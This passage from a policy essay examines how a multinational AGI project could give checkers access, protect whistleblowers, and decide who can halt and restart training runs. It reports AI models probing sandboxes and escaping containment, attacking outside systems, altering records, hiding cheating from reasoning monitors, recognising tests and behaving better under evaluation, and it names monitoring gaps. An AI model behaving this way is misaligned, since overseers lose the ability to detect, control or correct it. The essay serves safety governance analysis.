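| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and provides devices and workspace |

Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. METR had wanted a broader survey of misalignment than it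 got. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but observes that none examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. In a shared project, that would be the checker's main task. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would also matter more there, because a project might never release its strongest models. Transluce's agreement has a better feature, which is that the full findings go to a body above the company's management. The founders of a shared project could adopt this by sending unredacted reports to every partner government.

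### Secrecy against checking

Labs set some of these limits because they worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that labs have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The governments in a shared project would worry more about foreign spies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights.

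Everyone who enters the project might leak something. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a serious leak, independently of the others. A project of 50 people then has a 4.9% chance of a leak each year, and adding 20 checkers raises it to 6.8%. In a project of 1,000 people, the same 20 checkers raise it from 63.2% to 64.0%. Checkers would therefore add little to the danger in a large project, unless they could see much more than an ordinary engineer, as a good checker often would.

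The Manhattan Project gives security officials a reason to be especially wary of partners' staff. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. The Americans had relied on Britain to vet him, just as the founders of an AGI project would rely on each other if they accepted one another's security clearances. But the American physicist Theodore Hall also passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, so keeping the British out would not have stopped the leaks.

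Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argued the opposite in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expected the first developer of AGI to keep it secret for months while using it to speed up its own research. Only a few teams, the leaders and security staff would know what it could do, so few alignment specialists would be able to notice a mistake, and the people inside would tend to share the same optimism. Secrecy would also leave a handful of leaders in control of an extremely powerful system before the public or most of the government knew it existed. Kokotajlo had once thought openness would do more harm than secrecy because it would intensify the race.

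A shared project that gave its partners real access would partly meet his second objection, because several governments would know about the system. It would do less to meet the first, because officials in nine countries could all rely on the same small group of engineers to tell them whether the model was safe.

Critics and thieves mostly need different things. Critics can find errors in a safety case, a list of test results or a description of a worrying incident without having the weights, which a thief would want most. The project could therefore publish those documents and keep the weights under guard. Training methods are harder to handle because checkers need them to understand why a model misbehaves, but a rival could use them to build its own model. For those methods, a small group of cleared checkers could work on the project's premises and devices, as OpenAI's assessors do.

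Checkers also need to keep their test tasks secret, because tasks that a lab sees may end up in its training data, as the lab in the earlier example says happened. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have described a testing arrangement in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The researchers expect it to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by governments. A council could use this arrangement to check the score of 58 percent with fresh tasks the lab had no chance to study.

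### When the host controls a partner's checker

A host government may have its own reasons to keep a partner's checkers out, even if the lab is willing to admit them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced AI models, had long-standing arrangements to examine American labs' models before release. In September 2026 it lost pre-release access to several of them.

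The British institute did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, the first time Anthropic had left it out of testing before a release. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request by saying that the companies were American and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy may have required only that the United States test first.

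Accounts differ on why Britain did not get access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes this to a request from Washington. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee only that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access. British officials had earlier suggested to the Financial Times that American technology companies were themselves becoming more protectionist. An agency that depends on voluntary access may not learn whether the company or its government is refusing it.

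The US dropped the restriction in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), and Narayan confirmed it the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports him saying that he was very confident Britain could test the latest models, but that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

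Britain is one of America's closest allies, its institute has more money than any other government body that regularly tests these models, and the labs were used to working with it. The institute still lost access because of a request that required no new law or even a published order.

If the founders' agreement gives partners a right of access but lets the host look first and share afterwards, the host can postpone a partner's inspection until a training run has finished. If the project never releases the model, no launch date would limit the delay. The founders could avoid this by sending each test result and log to all of their checkers at the same time. The partners would then notice any interruption within hours.

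### Why full access may not settle the question

Even a checker who saw everything could be wrong about a model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a test can prove that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Better access reduces this problem but does not remove it. Test results may also not carry over to new circumstances. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test.

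Checking is also difficult because models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained the model o3 not to take covert actions that broke its rules, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often and behaved better when it did, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Apollo reports that its later work with OpenAI also found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

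Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Researchers revealed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Logs of a model's internal use similarly show how it behaves outside tests, which makes them more valuable to a checker than another round of tests.

The logs usually include the reasoning a model writes as it works. In the July attack this was often revealing, because the agents wrote openly about their plans to cheat. Other evidence suggests that checkers should rely on it less. When Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic put hints in questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it often kept cheating without writing about it. By 2026, Wijk and colleagues found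 snippets of agents' reasoning hard to interpret without extensive context. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had altered in small experiments, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler changes. A project can reduce that danger by keeping its official logs on systems the models cannot reach.

A checker will usually be more certain about what people did than about what a model might do. From logs and interviews, a checker can establish whether anyone used a checkpoint before its safety review, but not that the model will never deceive its users. Governments that want an enforceable rule would do better to require the review than to require an honest model, even though their goal is honesty.

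### What staff can report, and to whom

An employee may notice something that no record contains, such as a manager's decision not to run a test. To avoid relying only on individuals' courage to report, Hastings-Woodhouse would also require technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a halt, so that leaders had time to respond.

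For emergencies, she suggests a channel like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. CRITIC cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour in its first year, whereas OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

Staff also need a way to object to a decision that their leaders have already made. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with the agency's position on a safety matter can submit a written objection, called a differing professional opinion. A panel, usually of three people, reviews the objection and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can propose one of the panel members, appeal the decision to a higher official, and ask the commission to publish the file.

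Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013 to argue that the plant should shut until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The commission rejected his objection and then his appeal in 2014, and the plant was allowed to operate throughout. The commission had to answer him in detail, which it might not otherwise have done. But an AGI project would need a deadline of days for replies, and some objections might have to pause the disputed step until the panel replied.

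Employees will not use such a channel if they expect to lose their jobs for using it. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make private interviews less useful to later evaluators.

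Hastings-Woodhouse would strengthen American whistleblower law for a national project. Employees of government contractors can currently get protection if they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. An engineer who has seen one strange test result may not be able to show a specific danger, but could easily meet her standard.

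That change might not help a Japanese engineer whose government had lent her to a contractor lab in Texas. Her employer would be in Tokyo, so American employment protections might not cover her, and Japanese law would have little authority over the lab. The US government could cancel her visa or security clearance. If she told her own government about the checkpoint, she might break American export or secrecy law, even though Japan partly owned the project. If the project were an international organisation, its legal immunity could prevent her from suing it in a national court.

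The founders could close much of this gap before the project hired anyone. Their agreement could name officials in each member country who may receive safety reports, and require the host to treat a report to any of them as lawful. It could also give all staff the same right to compensation, whoever employed them. The host could still cancel an engineer's clearance and deny that her report was the reason, so she would need a quick appeal to a panel that included someone from her own country.

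## Who can stop the work, and what makes the stop hold?

After an engineer reports a dangerous result, someone has to act on it. The authority to stop work consists of the powers to start a halt, extend it and permit a restart. A project can give each power to a different person, and the power to permit a restart matters most.

Suppose any engineer can halt a six-week training run, but the lab's director can restart it an hour later. The halt delays the run by about 0.1%, and the director decides everything else. Whoever permits the restart judges whether the evidence justifies it and chooses whether to continue the old run, go back to an earlier saved copy or start over.

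The power to extend a halt matters more when work resumes by default, because a manager can then restart the run by doing nothing. If work stays stopped by default, nobody has to extend the halt.

Starting a halt matters more than deciding whether to restart when the harm could happen within minutes. If a model is copying itself to outside computers, a careful restart decision next week comes too late. In slower cases, such as the checkpoint that completes 58 percent of the AI research tasks, a halt only gives people time to think, and the restart decision determines what happens to the model.

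### What should have to be true before work resumes?

Companies and governments have paid much more attention to stopping AI than to restarting it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how to interrupt AI systems already in use, finds that current provisions almost entirely neglect "structured reopening", in which access returns in steps as evidence comes in. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that companies' safety policies give numbers for the level of capability that should force a company to act, but almost none for when work can resume. The one real exception it found was RAND's set of security levels for protecting model weights. Otherwise, policies tend to require only that the risk fall to an "acceptable" level.

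A capability limit cannot also serve as the standard for restarting work. A model that scored 58 percent before a halt will still score 58 percent a week later, so the safeguards around the model have to change before work restarts. For example, the council might require monitors to catch 95 percent of planted misuse attempts, or require the lab to move the weights to a more secure cluster.

The post also mentions a scheme by Alaga and Schuett that sets a stricter risk threshold for resuming work than for stopping it. For example, a project might halt when the estimated chance of a catastrophe rose above 1%, and restart only when it fell below 0.5%. The gap would make it harder for a lab to restart by revising its estimate from 1.1% to 0.9%.

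Quick attempts to patch bad behaviour can also reinforce it, Hastings-Woodhouse warns, because a model may learn to deceive its testers instead of behaving well. If the standard for restarting work required only that the behaviour no longer appear in tests, a lab could meet it with that kind of patch.

### A halt that any engineer can start

In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for an American government project, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could immediately halt a training run. The employee would need the help of only one other person, a designated officer. Senior staff would take turns as this officer and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

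The employee might then have an hour to send written reasons to the audit and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the safety board and a senior government official would hear of it within several more hours. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. If nobody resolved the concern at a lower level, the board would decide whether to resume training. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority for that decision.

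The President could also order an immediate halt, perhaps because of a diplomatic crisis with a country alarmed by American progress. The order would go through the same officer. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks for security, which would mean nobody could switch them off remotely.

Other dangerous or complicated workplaces give junior staff similar powers. Toyota lets anyone on a production line pull a cord if they suspect a fault. At many of its plants, the cord first calls a team leader, and the line stops at the end of the current work step unless the leader has cleared the problem. American law gives an engineer less help. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a task they reasonably fear could cause death or serious injury. But if an engineer refused to work on a training run, her colleagues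 could still continue it.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also have the project stop at four planned points. She calls them checkpoints, but "approval points" avoids confusion with saved copies of a model:

1. Before training begins, once the plans are final.
2. After initial training, before the further training that improves particular skills and adds safety features.
3. Before internal deployment, which the board could approve for some purposes and not others.
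4. Before the model gets wider permissions, such as access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each point, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, and work could proceed only if a supermajority of the board accepted it. The safety case would include a plan for emergencies that arose after internal deployment. The board would set the acceptable level of risk beforehand, much as American nuclear regulators require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

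Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A strict board might therefore approve very little. Its power to approve particular uses would help, because the board could let researchers use a model to look for flaws in the model's safeguards but forbid them to use it to design its successor.

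None of the four points falls in the middle of a training run. The checkpoint in the example scored 58 percent in week six, after the board approved the run and before it was due to see the model again. The project would then depend on an employee to halt the run, or on a rule that automatically stops it when the model crosses the limit. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to set such limits in advance, but a limit only helps if somebody tests the model during training and reports the score.

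### A Japanese engineer halts a run in Texas

In a shared project, the person who halts the work may be from a different country than the government that wants to resume it. Suppose the project has nine founders, each with one member on the safety board, and important decisions need six votes. A Japanese engineer at a contractor lab in Texas sees the score of 58 percent and halts the run with two weeks of training left.

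The United States wants to resume training because American officials believe the test tasks leaked and fear that a Chinese lab is close behind. Four of the nine board members, including the American, would allow it, but the other five would not.

| Time since the halt | Who decides | If work waits | If work continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The engineer, through the duty officer | Training stops | Training stops |
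| 1 hour | The lab's senior manager on duty | The manager has no power to restart, so the run stays stopped | The manager does not approve an extension, and the run restarts |
| 6 hours | The audit and risk teams | They send the board their findings while the run is stopped | They send the board their findings while the run continues |
| 48 hours | The board | Four members vote to restart, two short of six; the run stays stopped | Five members vote to halt, one short of six; the run continues |
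| 2 weeks | The governments | The US still needs two more votes, or safeguards that win them | Training has finished, about an hour late |

The people and their opinions are the same in both columns. When work continues by default, the lab also benefits if the board is slow to act. By the time the board votes, training has run for 47 of the 336 hours that remained, or 14%.

Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure combines the two defaults. In the first hours, a manager could apparently end a halt by refusing to approve a longer one. Once the halt reached the board, a split vote would keep the run stopped, because resuming takes a supermajority. A lab that wanted to continue would therefore try to end the halt before the board heard of it. The founders could prevent this by making every halt last until the board votes, unless a manager and a checker from another country agree to end it sooner.

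Under the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI, a rule that work stays stopped until a restart is approved would probably not restrain the US. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include restarts, so approving one would probably be an ordinary decision, which the US could make alone with its 52% of the votes. To protect the halt in Texas, the founders would have to add restarts to the list or give the decision to the board.

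Even then, the US, as host, could order the lab's American staff to restart the run. The founders could make that harder by appointing two duty officers from different countries. Either officer could halt the run, but both would have to enter a code to restart it. The US could still get around the codes, but not secretly. The halt order would also have to cover the saved checkpoint.

Partners also need to know that the work has actually stopped. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" for large training runs that would combine technical containment, ways of tracing computing power, and regulatory authority. In Texas, containment would keep the stopped machines from running the job, tracing would reveal whether the lab had moved it to another cluster, and regulatory authority would legally oblige the staff to obey. If any of these were missing, the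 five governments that wanted the halt might have to rely on the lab's own assurance that it had stopped.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a state needs to be able to monitor training within its borders even if it only wants to slow that training or steer it towards safer methods. Largely the same equipment and institutions would work for a full halt. Partners who expected to stop a run only once or twice would therefore have to pay for most of a permanent monitoring system.

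The halt would get harder to maintain the longer it lasted. If each of 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour, two idle days would cost $9.6 million, although the project could use some of the chips for safety tests. After several weeks, American officials would probably worry more about China than about the cost. *The Closing Window* argues that almost any sustained restraint requires international verification, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind.

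In the Forethought note, MacAskill proposes building up a lead first. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it could go slowly at crucial moments. He thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and he would accept reaching AGI sooner in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. But larger runs would also bring the dangerous abilities sooner, and a data centre ten times as large would cost ten times as much to leave idle.

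### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies stopped some of their own work in 2026 and decided for themselves when to restart it. OpenAI's earliest pause that summer involved a model built to work for long periods without help. OpenAI wrote in July that the model often kept trying when it met a barrier, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user, and that it looked for ways out of its sandbox, the restricted computing environment meant to contain it. The company stopped employees from using the model and built a new monitoring system.

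OpenAI tested the system by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, the monitors caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. The post objects that OpenAI never published the standard the safeguards had to meet, so outsiders could not tell whether they had met it. OpenAI had also left these safeguards off during the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

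The Hugging Face attack led to a broader pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

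Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout OpenAI's two-week pause. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and much of the work on Astra was waiting for more secure systems.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests after the company accidentally gave them internet access. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped all of its work.

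OpenAI paused training in September after an automatic shutdown failed. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

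A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity by default if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If this alert had counted as highest priority, staff should have stopped the run about two hours sooner. A good default rule therefore needs a tested way to carry it out and someone who will act when the automatic method fails.

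This pause covered training, evaluations and any use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not resume training the model that escaped, because it planned a fresh run with better alignment.

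Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access. The company fixed the flaws and now blocks internet access during frontier training until it considers its safeguards adequate. These repairs are evidence that a short pause can be useful, because OpenAI had not known about the flaws.

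OpenAI published its account of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks afterwards. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported that their pilot review earlier in the year found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards then in use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

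Outsiders could therefore comment on OpenAI's safeguards, but OpenAI did not wait for their agreement. The US government may have had some influence, since both companies were going through a voluntary federal review, but Axios noted that the review's details were not public. Employees' influence was less formal. Andrew Freedman, head of the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in August that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause.

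OpenAI has since made its rules for continuing work more formal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the September pause ended, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In a shared project, a partner government would want both the review and the oversight to be mandatory, and would want its own representative on the committee.

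### Penalties that hurt the project too

A rule against restarting a run without permission will mean little unless labs and governments expect to be punished for breaking it. Under the Forethought note's penalties, countries outside the project that refuse to stop training frontier models lose cheap access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a share of the equity. The note sets out no comparable scale of penalties for members or contractors. The obvious penalties for them vary in how much they would hurt the project itself.

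| Penalty | What the offender loses | What the project loses |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding part of a lab's fee | Income | Little, unless the lab cuts staff or safety work |
| Refusing a lab the right to sell products based on the model | Possibly a very large market | Its share of the revenue |
| Replacing the lab | The contract | Months of work and the engineers who know the model |
| Withholding chips from a member | Future computing power | The same computing power, if the member hosts the project's data centres |
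| Suspending a member's votes | Its say in decisions | Little at first, but the member may stop cooperating |
| Expelling a member | Access, and perhaps its equity | The member's money, staff and data centres, and its promise not to build a rival |

Refusing commercial rights looks like the best penalty for a lab. Granting them is a major decision under the draft treaty, so members with just over a third of the votes could deny them to a lab that had broken the rules. Formal enforcement would take two thirds. The refusal would cost the project some revenue but would not interrupt its work. It would deter a lab much less if the project never meant to sell the model.

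Suspending a member's voting rights would disrupt the project little, but it is difficult to bring about. Before the European Union can suspend a member's voting rights, all the other members must agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. The European Commission began this procedure against Poland in 2017, but Hungary promised to block it, and it ended in 2024 without a suspension. Withholding money took fewer votes, and in December 2022 a qualified majority of the EU's governments froze about €6.3 billion meant for Hungary.

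An AGI project would have more trouble punishing its largest member. The US could block its own punishment unless the treaty barred the accused from voting. If the US were barred, the other members would have 48% of the votes, and punishment would need two thirds of that, or 32 percentage points. The other eight founders hold 15, so they would need 17 more from countries that had bought equity or belonged to the group in good standing. Some of those countries might depend on American companies for their AI.

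Expelling a member would be the harshest penalty and perhaps the most self-defeating. Members promise not to train frontier models outside the project, and an expelled government would probably no longer consider itself bound by it. If the project expelled the US, it would create a rival with half of its data centres and most of the leading labs. Expelling New Zealand would do the project little harm, but New Zealand is also much less likely to restart a training run against the others' wishes.

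Partners could instead withdraw in protest. The United States left the ITER fusion project in 1999 and rejoined in 2003. The remaining partners carried on with a cheaper design, which they could do because construction had not started and no part of the reactor was on US territory. If Japan and Germany left an AGI project over the restart in Texas, training could continue without them, and they would lose their votes on the next run.

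A deposit would avoid some of these problems. Before training began, each member and lab could place money with a bank in a neutral country. If one of them breached the standards, an independent panel could award its deposit to the other members. The project would lose nothing, and nobody would have to persuade the offender to pay. The sum would have to be large compared with what the offender might gain. A deposit of $10 billion might deter a lab from hiding a test result, but it would do little to deter a government that expected AGI to decide a war.

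### When members abuse the power to halt

Making work easier to stop also makes it easier to stop for a bad reason. A foreign spy, a rival lab's supporter or an employee opposed to the whole project could raise repeated false alarms. A government could vote against a restart to press for a larger share of the contracts. Critics can also argue that a project that halts too often will lose to a less careful and more dangerous developer.

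How much time a project loses to false alarms depends mostly on how long each halt lasts. Suppose 500 employees can halt a run, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing so without good reason. The project would then have five unnecessary halts a year on average, which add up to five hours if each lasts an hour, or fifteen days if each lasts three days while the board gathers.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes requiring a senior person's approval for any halt longer than an hour. She also considers letting employees only request a halt, which the audit or risk team would have to review quickly. This would give a saboteur less power, but a reviewer might take too long in a real emergency. Some researchers think it possible, though speculative, that an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. Because it may be impossible to rule this out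 beforehand, she regards letting all staff halt work immediately as the most cautious policy.

Her one-hour limit is less suitable for a project with several governments, because the senior person would probably work for the contractor or the host. The founders could instead let a halt last 48 hours without approval, but refuse a second halt on the same grounds unless the employee had new evidence. The five false alarms would then stop work for at most ten days a year. Punishing honest mistakes would also discourage real warnings, so the project should penalize only people who invented evidence or took money to stop the work.

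Bargaining by governments calls for different safeguards. Technical experts with fixed terms would have less reason than diplomats to trade a restart for a contract. The rules could also require the board, when it extends a halt, to state in writing which tests or repairs would end it. Once an independent team confirmed that the lab had met those conditions, the run would restart unless six members voted to keep it stopped. A government that wanted to prolong the halt to win a larger share of the contracts would then have to raise a technical objection, which engineers from the other countries could test.

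## Does sharing control make safety standards easier or harder to enforce?

A project run by one government would have only one member, so it would not have to stop members from agreeing to a restart in exchange for a larger share of the contracts. But it would also have no partner able to keep a dangerous run stopped. The alternative to both kinds of project is for companies to keep building AI separately under government regulation. Bostrom's plan for globally owned companies is one version of this.

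The obstacles to halting the training run after the checkpoint scored 58 percent would differ in each arrangement. In a US-only project, the engineer's report would go up a single chain of command, and the President could stop the run that afternoon or order it to continue. In a shared project, officials from nine governments might see the report and any of them could object, but they might need days to agree on what to do. If one of several regulated companies were training the model, a regulator could halt the run without losing anything of its own. But it would first have to learn of the score, and the company's rivals would keep training in the meantime.

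### The case for sharing control

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill compares an international project with regulated companies, a US-only project and a project led by the United Nations. The main advantage over regulated companies is that the project would probably have a monopoly, so labs that now worry about losing customers to one another would have less reason to cut a test short. One advantage over a US-only project is that several countries' resources could produce a larger lead over competitors. The project could then pause while AI was rapidly improving itself, and would be under less pressure to develop dangerous military uses. MacAskill thinks a UN project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but he considers it less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

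Safety standards are easier to enforce on a project with a longer lead, because each pause uses up a smaller share of it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A four-week halt would use about 13% of that lead. A company only three weeks ahead of its closest competitor would fall into second place during the same halt, so its managers would resist the halt much harder.

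MacAskill also expects a coalition of democracies to restrain its worst member. He thinks few leaders of democracies want to rule as dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader chosen at random. Suppose each leader has a 10% chance of being someone who would misuse the project, independently of the others. A project controlled by one leader would then carry that 10% risk. If nine governments had one vote each, the chance that a majority had such leaders would be about 0.09%. However, MacAskill's plan gives the US 52% of the votes, so the American leader could settle ordinary decisions alone, and the risk for those decisions would still be 10%.

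Belfield reaches a similar preference by ranking a private project, a national one and a US-led allied one on seven properties.

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a harmful race | Allied | Private | National |
| Avoiding violent conflict | Allied | Private | National |
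| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

The ranking reflects Belfield's judgement rather than measurement. He writes that the field has no consensus on the question and that he wants to contribute to the debate, not resolve it. The ranking also doesn't show how large the differences are, so the allied project might be slightly or far safer than a national one. It ranks last for feasibility, which could outweigh everything else if governments never managed to start it.

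Safety is the most important entry for enforcement. Belfield calls a project safe if it deploys advanced AI only after rigorous tests show that the system is safe and aligned with what people want. He ranks companies last because competition pushes them to release products quickly and they do not bear the full cost of the harm they cause. He ranks the allied project first partly because it would have several decision-makers. But in his plan the allies could only advise, so the project would have one decision-maker and several critics, which is a weaker reason to rank it above a national project. His definition of safety concerns deployment, so it might not cover a model the project used only for its own research.

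### What sharing costs

MacAskill's main worry about an international project is that it would be more bureaucratic than a US-only one. A slow project might fall behind its competitors, or make mistakes that let an AI system escape control. Belfield's closest model for his allied project is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the US leads and its allies share the costs in return for work and access. He admits that the programme is notoriously over budget and behind schedule.

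Some supporters of centralisation see slowness as an advantage because it would leave more time to solve safety problems, but that depends on which decisions are slow. Taking three months to approve a training run gives checkers three more months to prepare, while taking that long to order a halt is dangerous. Bureaucracy would probably delay both approvals and halts, along with the safety research, unless the founders made work wait for approval by default.

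Sharing control can also blur responsibility, because each government may assume that another has looked closely. Suppose one careful checker catches 90% of breaches. If nine governments relied on one another and their checkers each caught only 20%, together they would catch about 87%, even if their mistakes were independent. Nine careful checkers would miss almost nothing, but the founders would get that benefit only if each government had a particular task, such as repeating the tests or reading the logs, and had to sign its own report.

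A shared project would involve more people, buildings and networks than one run by a single government, and thieves could attack any of them. It is less clear whether a shared project would be more vulnerable to theft than separate companies. If a foreign intelligence service had a 50% chance of stealing the weights from one well-guarded project, and a 33% chance at each of three companies, it would have a 70% chance of stealing them from at least one company. Each company would have to cut its risk to about 21% to match the single project. But a single project might hold a better model, which would attract more determined thieves.

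Enforcement may suffer most from the loss of outsiders who understand the technology. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic responded by running the same test on other models. A project with a monopoly would have no competitor eager to find its faults and no comparable model to test against. A US-only project would have the same problem. Partner governments could reduce this problem by keeping their own skilled testers, but those testers would work for the project's owners.

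### Would one Western project concentrate too much power?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes the fullest case against merging the developers. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on the study of AI-enabled coups, conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad", but say they are very uncertain. They mostly consider a single American project, because they assume nearly all leading Western labs will be American.

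They accept that one project would reduce racing among Western labs, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies down. Competition can also make companies safer by giving them reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and sell products that customers trust.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. But China might respond by merging its own developers, working faster and trying harder to steal the model weights. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

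Hadshar and Davidson's central objection is that a single project would be much more powerful than any company is now. It would work closely with the US government, have no Western competitor, and have little commercial reason to let anyone else use its best systems. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose misconduct, including secret loyalties. The founders could write checks and balances into the project, but these would be a matter of policy, and later leaders could abandon them. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had become extremely powerful. Commercial pressure is more reliable, because a company that stopped sharing its models would lose customers.

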